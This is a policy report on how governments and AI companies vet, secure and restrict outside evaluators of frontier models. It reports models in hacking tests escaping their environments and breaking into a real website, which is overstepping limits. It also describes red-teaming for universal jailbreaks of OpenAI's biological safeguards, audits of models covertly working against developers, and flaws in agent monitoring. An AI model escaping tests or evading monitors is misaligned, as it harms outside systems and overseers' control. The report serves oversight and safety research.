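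A classified finding would probably have taken longer to fix, since any engineers without clearances would have had to wait for an unclassified version. The disclosure OpenAI describes also followed a sensible order, with the developer getting everything at once and the public getting an outline after the repair.

The early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had no provision for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The centre did publish some of its own work, including evaluations that described security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

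A week after Trump signed the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight within the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* that the centre had already been told to withdraw its announcement of the May agreements soon after it appeared.

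Later that month, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to ask two White House officials to let the centre keep publishing where possible. He agreed that the NSA should examine threats to national security, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He treated secret tests and public reports as compatible, since a different agency could do each.

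The pause was still in force five months later. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

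Some critics fear that this arrangement will let political staff soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either is possible, but the first is harder to check now that the centre has stopped publishing its results. Readers cannot compare unpublished results with what officials say about a model, and if the results go only to the White House, outsiders cannot tell whether someone has changed them.

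The centre's independence from industry was already in question. It describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government and tests models only with their developers' agreement. For these reasons, Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the centre's evaluations may be rigorous but aren't independent of the companies. Clearances for the testers wouldn't help with either kind of pressure.

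Some work connected with the centre still reaches the public. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, released a chemistry benchmark developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* says it contains 600 questions on topics that have both good and bad uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The company published these general results but kept the test data private, which is close to what the Frontier Model Forum recommends for biology. A partner's benchmark doesn't replace the centre's own reports on its findings about a particular company's model.

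### Executive Order 14409

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the most sensitive testing towards the intelligence agencies. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies formally share the work, but De Mooy describes the group as led by the NSA, and the NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

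The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, who by November was also CAISI's acting director.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building will be covered. If so, it can give officials up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their weaknesses early. The government helps choose these partners. The public may have to wait considerably longer for access.

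The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for AI models. It is also much narrower than its title suggests, because the classified benchmark measures only hacking. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't reach the threshold, so the order doesn't cover several of the audits in which a leak could kill the most people.

Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk (the risk that someone with authorised access will misuse it). The order doesn't specify what vetting would satisfy the insider-risk condition. Anyone who works directly with the classified benchmark needs a clearance, but there is no general requirement that a developer's staff be cleared. Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Budd reads the order as leaving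 this choice to the NSA's director too. A developer with no cleared employees could therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold without being allowed to see which tests it had passed.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the system could miss a dangerous model if a big developer refuses to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of several companies' models on federal systems would make those systems an attractive target.

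The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The next day it briefed a group of companies and told them it wouldn't publish the document. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would get the details, which would leave other developers, outside researchers and allied governments without them. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

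A document can be kept private without being classified. The order calls for a classified benchmark but doesn't mention classifying the framework, which companies must be able to use even though most of their staff lack clearances. The government could therefore publish most of the framework without changing how it protects the benchmark.

Pressure to publish the framework grew over the following weeks. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for publication, and that open-source developers had been largely left out of the previews. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, there was still no public definition of the covered models, as the Federation of American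 Scientists pointed out.

Since then the White House has added a second system. At the end of September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams that do the checks. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The force met the companies in early December to discuss the next steps. The companies promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year and want the committee to first meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Private auditors are therefore about to examine the companies while the NSA tests their models under a separate arrangement. The two groups may well find the same weaknesses, but the auditors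 could be free to discuss a finding that officials would have to keep secret.

### How UK AISI does it

UK AISI is part of a government department, but it recruits heavily from universities and AI companies. In its job advertisements, it has typically required the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the basic check that employers carry out themselves. It has also preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check and said that some posts need a higher clearance. It has encouraged foreign applicants, including people who don't meet the usual nationality rules for government jobs. The advertisements suggest that the institute matches the clearance to the post, but they don't show how many current staff hold Security Check (SC) or Developed Vetting (DV) clearance.

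Its work with OpenAI in 2025 shows how much access such a team can get. From May that year, it tested the safeguards that are meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI provided:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of its models with some protections removed
- its internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations
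- the option to switch off individual protections, and an exemption from the system that bans suspicious users

The testers looked for "universal" weaknesses, which would let a person get past the safeguards on many harmful questions rather than one. They met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week. When they found a problem, OpenAI changed the safeguard and the testing began again. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, its enforcement of the rules and the training of its filters.

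Near the end, the testers could still find universal weaknesses, but only with sophisticated techniques. Their attempts also set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before succeeding. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in reporting a good outcome, but the company acknowledges that the safeguards could still be beaten.

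These testers probably learned more about misusing a frontier model than most people with a Top Secret clearance ever will. Their findings weren't state secrets, and they were useful because they reached OpenAI's engineers within days.

UK AISI also publishes more than its American counterparts. It was cautious at first. Its May 2024 report identified five models only by colour, which let readers see what frontier models could do without learning which was the easiest to misuse. Later that year, it and the American institute published joint reports that named the models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, soon after their release. It has since reported on trends across many models and on individual ones, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other researchers can repeat some kinds of test.

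The public still sees only part of the work. OpenAI's account gives the number and general type of the weaknesses but leaves out the text that would let someone exploit them. UK AISI has shown that a government tester can publish its conclusions while protecting dangerous details. But because developers cooperate voluntarily, it has a reason to avoid publishing anything that would make them stop, so some unwelcome conclusions may stay unpublished.

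### Secret criteria and arbitrary decisions

The Trump administration keeps secret the rules that determine which models the government reviews, as well as individual findings. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was heading for a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The order forbids a compulsory licence, but a voluntary process can feel compulsory to a company that fears the consequences of refusing.

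Some events over the summer support him. De Mooy lists the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models under an export control order and the two weeks in which OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group. By August, about 100 organisations had early access to models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. The shutdown and the limited release show why developers might want written rules, but both came before the framework was finished, so they don't show how it works in practice.

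De Mooy accepts that the government should review models that are good at hacking and that some of the details should stay classified. She objects that without published criteria, the outcome depends on a company's relationships with officials. A developer can't predict whether it will face a review, and if it thinks a decision is wrong, it can't argue against reasoning it isn't allowed to see. Companies in the briefings can at least ask questions, but a small developer outside them has to plan a release without knowing whether a review will delay it.

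The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, but there are some good reasons to hide a test. Attackers would learn where to concentrate from a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA, and they might also learn what the agency can and can't detect. Developers could also train a model on the published questions, by accident or on purpose, raising or lowering its score without changing its real abilities. Scale AI kept the data for its chemistry benchmark private to avoid this kind of problem.

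In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Taylor, who set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, wants public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Public tests let anyone check a claim, but models can become familiar with them. Secret tests avoid that problem, but outsiders have to trust whoever runs them. Using both would make sense, because a large gap between a model's scores on similar public and secret tests would suggest that one of them was misleading.

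De Mooy's main answer to the secrecy problem comes from export control. For decades, the United States has restricted exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, so a company could tell whether the rules applied to its product. It kept the methods officials used to assess the technology classified. She proposes doing the same for AI by publishing the capabilities that trigger a review and keeping the tests that measure them secret.

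The comparison works better for some thresholds than for others, because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key but there is no agreed unit of hacking ability. The nearest equivalent is the amount of computation used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10^26 operations, while the European Union uses 10^25, a tenth as much. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger. Better methods produce the same ability with less computation, and a little extra training afterwards can make a model much better at hacking without taking it over the threshold.

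De Mooy would therefore use a published number only as a first screen. Developers whose models exceeded it would expect a review, and officials would then use the classified tests to determine whether the model was dangerous. Officials would also need to check for important changes after training and update the criteria as the technology changed. A dangerous model could still fall below the number, so the government would need a way to review smaller models that looked unusually capable. That brings back some discretion, but officials would use it only for exceptions.

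Many of the rules she wants public would reveal nothing about the tests. The government could set a deadline for each review and let the developer release the model if officials missed the deadline, unless they used a separate legal power to stop the release. It could give developers written reasons, with any secret parts removed, and let them appeal to another authority. It could also publish the number of models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. None of this would help someone attack a computer network, so the case for keeping these rules secret is much weaker than the case for hiding the test questions.

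Publishing the rules wouldn't show whether the secret tests were any good. The Federation of American Scientists would have the Pentagon-funded research centres check the tests, and leave the final decision to cleared officials. It compares this to FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use, which relies on outside assessors. The extra step would take time and money, but the centres' cleared staff could examine the NSA's benchmark without making it public. They might find that a test was too easy, or that it measured knowledge of hacking instead of the ability to hack. A developer who suspected that the rules favoured its rivals would still need to read them.

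## How do AI companies vet and restrict outside auditors?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their laboratories, and Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a matching promise on 12 September, offering "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

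The phrase is vague. Not all employees can see everything either, and someone who works on a chat app may be unable to open an unreleased model. But an ordinary employee can message a colleague on another team and ask what went wrong last week. By the end of November both companies had announced terms for embedded evaluators, and those terms differ most on this kind of informal contact.

### OpenAI's approved employees

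On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each covering a different subject. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro summarises the rest.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will work with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
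| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial, error and reward | Checkpoints from that run, records of the model's actions in training and testing, monitoring records |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models | Problems that arise during training | Models' internals, using Goodfire's own software |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training | Those tests |

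METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. This is useful because an auditor who can only answer the developer's questions is unlikely to find a problem the developer hasn't thought of. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

More is public about Apollo's terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Apollo can see relevant code and training results, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. Its access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, or because sharing isn't technically feasible, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise will be hard to check, because an embarrassing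 document may also contain trade secrets, and Apollo can't judge a document it hasn't seen.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company contacts the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She also said that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

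These limits could hide the evidence an auditor most needs. A finished safety report records what a team decided, but chat messages from the week before may show that a manager overruled an engineer's objection. An employee who thinks a colleague rigged a test also has good reason to speak to an auditor without the company knowing, but the list of approved employees makes that difficult.

OpenAI has some reason to be careful about giving auditors access to its Slack, which probably contains personnel matters, release plans and secrets unrelated to the audit. Staff might also write less frankly if they knew outsiders were reading. But OpenAI could give auditors access to only the channels that concern the models under review, or let them request searches for particular terms.

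OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Her statement can be true even if assessors get less access than employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners, but he concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

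### Anthropic's three levels of access

A month earlier, Anthropic had given six METR researchers access much closer to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture (how their parts are designed and connected).

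Apart from those three categories, Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to the company post quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company is encouraging them to do so. An Anthropic engineer can therefore work out in advance what they may tell an auditor, without checking whether their name is on a list.

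The ban on architecture could still matter. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning, which would be less effective if a design moved more of the reasoning out of the text. METR might see the effects in its tests without being able to confirm the cause. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that this kind of restriction is a common sticking point, because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

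Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three levels, and METR is the only one at the highest. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

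Anthropic says the rules differ because its other partnerships are at an early stage, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. The levels therefore seem to reflect how far a relationship has developed rather than how dangerous the findings could be, so an evaluator could move up a level while its subject remained just as hazardous. A company might still sensibly put its biology reviewers under the tightest rules, since biology can produce some of the most hazardous findings.

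Anthropic says an outside evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. None of these requirements concerns whether the individual auditor can keep a secret, although Anthropic acknowledges that some of its safety information could help malicious people.

### Who chooses the auditors, and who pays them

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. However, those examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't replace one with somebody it prefers. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about the evaluators' independence.

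Anthropic's choice of Accenture drew a more specific objection. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic and Accenture run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide also reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

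The letter's objection is strong. Companies pay their own financial auditors too, but after the Enron scandal the United States barred accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Lawmakers worried that a firm would go easy on an audit client to protect a larger consulting contract. Faculty could face similar pressure even if nobody at Anthropic asks for a favourable report, because Faculty's parent company would lose more than the audit fee if the partnership ended. But a large consultancy has many other clients, so it could probably survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small audit firm could. The evaluators who object could also compete for the work themselves.

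Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, reportedly because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. An auditor in that position might still hesitate to spoil its chance of a later offer. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much independent evidence.

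METR avoids some of these problems by taking donations instead of payment for its risk assessments. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it can't do most of its work without the access and free model use that Anthropic, OpenAI and others give it. A developer that dislikes one report could offer less access for the next. No conflict-of-interest policy can remove that pressure, though METR promises to disclose any conflicts it can't resolve.

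### Escorts, company laptops and work for rivals

Before the November agreements, OpenAI tried a stricter arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

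The researchers still did useful work under these controls, finding several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting the safeguards it had in use, though METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. Escorts would be harder to use for a team of six over four months, as at Apollo. The company would need employees with enough time and technical knowledge to follow the work, and staff are unlikely to answer an auditor frankly while another employee is listening.

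A company laptop is less intrusive than an escort. The developer can control which files it opens, keep records of its use and take it back when the audit ends. The laptop protects hazardous findings as well as trade secrets, as long as the auditor doesn't write the findings down elsewhere, but neither a laptop nor an escort can stop the auditor from remembering them.

AI companies are especially worried that evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. One possible response is to bar auditors from working at two laboratories at once. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. It published a review of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, between two reviews of different parts of Anthropic's August risk report. Because there are so few skilled evaluators, such a ban would force some developers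 to use less experienced ones.

A ban on individuals would do less damage. METR could keep one team at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, with a waiting period before anyone changed sides. It already separates its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only researchers who work on a model's evaluation can see that model's answers. Everyone uses an invented animal name for an unreleased model, such as "playful-panda", so that colleagues don't learn which company built it.

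But keeping teams apart can also block warnings about serious weaknesses. If METR's team at one company found a serious flaw in a safeguard, its team at the other might be the only outsiders able to check for the same flaw there. A rule written to protect training methods should therefore let auditors pass on an urgent warning about a misuse pathway, perhaps through the two companies' security staff.

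### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An audit can also lead a company to discipline its own staff for what they tell outsiders. In early October, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, became public. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes that report and OpenAI's first statement, which said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". In a longer statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach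 of trust'* reproduces, OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no details of the breach.

The fired researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but had not specified what he said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing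 any intellectual property. The three researchers' published letter says he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

No public evidence settles which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect, but outsiders can't check this. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Korbak had the same fear. The November agreement with METR suggests that OpenAI hasn't pulled back so far.

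The dispute could still make audits less informative. Wang warned that employees would conclude that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups could be next. An employee who isn't sure what they may tell an auditor will tend to say too little, and the auditor may never notice what was left out. OpenAI has a list of employees who may talk to Apollo, but those employees also need to know what they may say. Written limits would let OpenAI point to the rule an employee had broken and let employees prove they had followed the rules.

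### When the auditor's own systems fail

The summer of 2026 also showed that outside testing can cause harm even when everyone involved is trustworthy. In several hacking tests, models reached real computer systems outside the test environment. Evaluators had run the models with weaker safeguards to measure what they could do.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two cases from tests run by outside evaluators. In the first, UK AISI had deliberately given models internet access so they could download tools, and it later identified 19 events in which they went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. In the second, Irregular, a private testing company, mistakenly left an environment connected to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that happened to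 share the name of an invented target. Anthropic had reported three similar incidents on 30 July, also in an outside evaluator's environment.

These incidents resulted from how the evaluators set up the tests and how the models behaved, so vetting the testers more thoroughly wouldn't have prevented any of them. UK AISI vets its staff, and the models it was testing still went too far.

OpenAI responded by promising to review its rules on when outside evaluators can have internet access, how they handle login details and when they must stop a test. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security, including stronger isolation for programs that run code written by a model. But those requirements are for the company's own research systems, and it announced none for outside evaluators at the same time.

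Anthropic went further and asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with weaker hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them. In outline, evaluators should:

- run tests in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and check the seal before each evaluation
- let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins
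- confirm that the task is possible, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way outside it
- tell the model exactly what it may and may not do
- monitor the model throughout, and stop the test if it goes out of bounds

Anthropic had paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them with these practices in place. The practices are sensible and specific, but each evaluator will need engineers to carry them out, which is easier for a large company than for a university group. They also cover only the test environment, so an evaluator could follow all of them and still lose its report.

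Outside attackers also target audit organisations. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models through its account. They used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before METR noticed. Large evaluations routinely use many credits, and the developer had provided these for free, so METR received no bill that would have revealed the theft. The researcher whose system exposed the key had no access to sensitive material.

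In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally left open a route to a database containing some outputs from private models. An independent security researcher found and reported the problem. METR found no evidence that the hackers had discovered the flaw or seen any private data, but it treated both incidents as near misses. It has since hired a head of security and moved its public services onto separate systems.

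METR deserves credit for publishing this, since other evaluators may have had similar problems and said nothing. The incidents also show how hard it is for a small organisation to protect the secrets of several much richer companies on its computers.

METR's public description of its data shows another weakness in how auditors protect dangerous findings. METR sorts information into four categories by sensitivity. The most sensitive category covers developers' business secrets, such as training processes and release dates. The next covers results from private models and models without safeguards. Unpublished results that involve only public models and information are in a lower category, where METR tries to make work easier for its researchers.

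This order makes sense for protecting developers, but it could put a working method for getting harmful help from a public model in the lower category, even though anyone who saw the method could use it the same day. METR says the published scheme is simplified, and most of its work concerns what models do by themselves rather than how people misuse them. An organisation that tests for weapons or hacking misuse would need to classify each finding by the harm it could do, whether or not the model is public.

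### No clearance in the announced terms

The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced for outside evaluators don't require a government clearance or a specific background check, but the contracts aren't public and could require either. OpenAI's *Supplier security measures* tells suppliers to follow industry-standard practices for vetting staff, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI treats an unpaid nonprofit as a supplier. "Industry standard" is also vague, since a bank and a software start-up would check very different things.

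The checks that are public are ones auditors apply to themselves. METR does background and reference checks when it hires, then trains each new employee individually in confidentiality, including practice at deflecting awkward questions. METR also warns in its policy about small slips, such as putting a secret in the name of a calendar event shown on the screen outside a meeting room. It has a Type I certificate under SOC 2, a common standard for how companies protect data. Type I covers the design of the controls at one point in time, while Type II would test whether they worked over a period of months.

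This is ordinary good practice for an employer that handles confidential material, and it is probably enough for most audits. Training people not to discuss confidential material in conversation may prevent more leaks than interviewing their neighbours would. But a developer that relies on an evaluator's own hiring checks may not know how thorough they were, and another evaluator could do much less and still get the same access. Developers could set a common minimum for anyone who will see the most hazardous findings, such as a check of identity, criminal record and financial conflicts. They should apply it to their own employees too.

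## Can technical controls take the place of vetting?

Technical controls limit what auditors are able to do, so they don't rely on a guess about future behavior, as background checks do. They also work on auditors who are careless or have been tricked by a spy, need no sponsor, and work the same way for auditors from any country. If these controls were good enough, developers could let in a wide range of experts within days instead of waiting months for clearances. They are already fairly good at stopping an auditor from stealing a model, but much worse at containing what the auditor learns from it.

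### Testing a model from a distance

In their 2024 paper on the limits of black-box access (seeing only a model's outputs), Casper and colleagues describe several ways for developers to give auditors more without losing control of the model. One is a research interface, which lets the auditor run tests on the developer's servers from somewhere else. It might work like this:

1. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives the auditor a temporary account.
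2. The auditor sends instructions, such as "retrain the model on these examples, then ask it these questions" or "record the activity in this layer while the model answers".
3. The server checks that the auditor may run the test, then runs it and logs the request.
4. The auditor receives the results, but never the weights.

Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access", because the auditor can study the model with every technique available to someone who has the weights, but can't copy the weights. Part of the idea was already in use when they wrote, since OpenAI let customers retrain GPT-3.5 through an interface while the model stayed on its servers.

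Keeping the weights on a server doesn't always keep them secret, because an auditor can work out weights from test results. For example, a tiny part of a model might multiply two incoming numbers by two weights and add the results. If the auditor sees that inputs of 1 and 2 produce 8, and that inputs of 3 and 1 produce 9, they can use school algebra to find that the weights are 2 and 3. A real model has billions of weights and more complicated arithmetic, but a computer can send a great many requests. Hurel and colleagues note that researchers have already stolen part of a commercial language model.

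But showing an auditor a small sample of the weights would probably do little harm. A simple ban on sharing weights would therefore block some safe requests and allow some dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone settle the dispute. That person would need to be independent, or the developer could block an awkward test by calling it a security risk.

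In 2024 nobody had worked out how to make such an interface flexible, thorough and secure at once. Newer tools such as secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could help. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that protects the data inside it even from the machine's operator, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that these tools still needed to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to run. Secure enclaves, for instance, required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

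### Writing the tests on a mock model

An auditor can also write tests without seeing the real model. In another design that Casper and colleagues discuss, the developer gives the auditor complete access to mock versions of the model and its data. Once the tests work on the mock versions, the auditor submits them to the developer, who runs them on the real model and data.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much of a model's training data concerns dangerous laboratory work. The mock dataset might contain a thousand invented documents in the same format as the real ones. The auditor writes a program to count documents on certain topics, corrects it on the mock data until it works, and submits it to be run on the real data. The auditor gets back a single percentage and never reads a real document.

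This method suits questions that an auditor can define in advance. It is much less suitable for adversarial tests, because testers usually choose each attempt after reading the model's last answer, and the mock model won't have the real one's weaknesses. The developer also receives every test before running it, which gives a dishonest company time to prepare.

### Working in a sealed room

Casper and colleagues recommend a secure research environment on the developer's premises for auditors who need unrestricted white-box access (a full view of the model's weights and internals). The auditor would typically use a computer with no outside connection, and software would record each session. If the auditor wanted to take away a chart or notes, a staff member would first check them for weights, code and other secrets. Statistical agencies have long used similar rules to let researchers study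 confidential tax and health records.

A sealed room lets auditors work more flexibly than an interface does, with little risk that they will copy or reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. It employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. These inspectors don't need a security clearance from each country they visit, although a country can refuse a particular inspector. This is encouraging for AI audits, where a clearance requirement would exclude many foreign experts.

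Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was hosting outside researchers, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. But working on site doesn't guarantee deep access. METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that three researchers spent six days there, were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved.

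Recording every session also lets the developer learn from the logs how the auditor looks for problems. The company could then use them to train its next model to pass the same tests. It would be safer to let only the security staff read the logs, or to have an outside body hold them until someone suspects a leak.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access* sorts these possibilities into three Access Levels (ALs), each of which includes everything in the level before it. ALs describe what an evaluator receives, whereas Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

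| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with versions that lack safety training and the option to switch off filters | Sensitive topics in the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; how well its filters work | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box (a partial view of internals), with retraining on the auditor's own data | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | Models with a significant jump in ability |
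| AL3 | White-box, with direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; adversarial prompts from safety training | More than 20 working days | Models with a very large jump in ability, or whose release depends on the results |

In January 2026, *Expanding External Access* judged AL2 clearly feasible for developers but treated AL3 as experimental, because no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a model with private weights. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, which will study the internals of OpenAI's models, is a step toward such access.

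Even at AL1, an auditor can question a version of the model that never learned to refuse harmful requests. At AL3, the auditor also receives the developer's own hazardous material, such as its collection of adversarial prompts. A sealed room can protect that collection because the file exists before the auditor arrives.

### How much access does an audit need?

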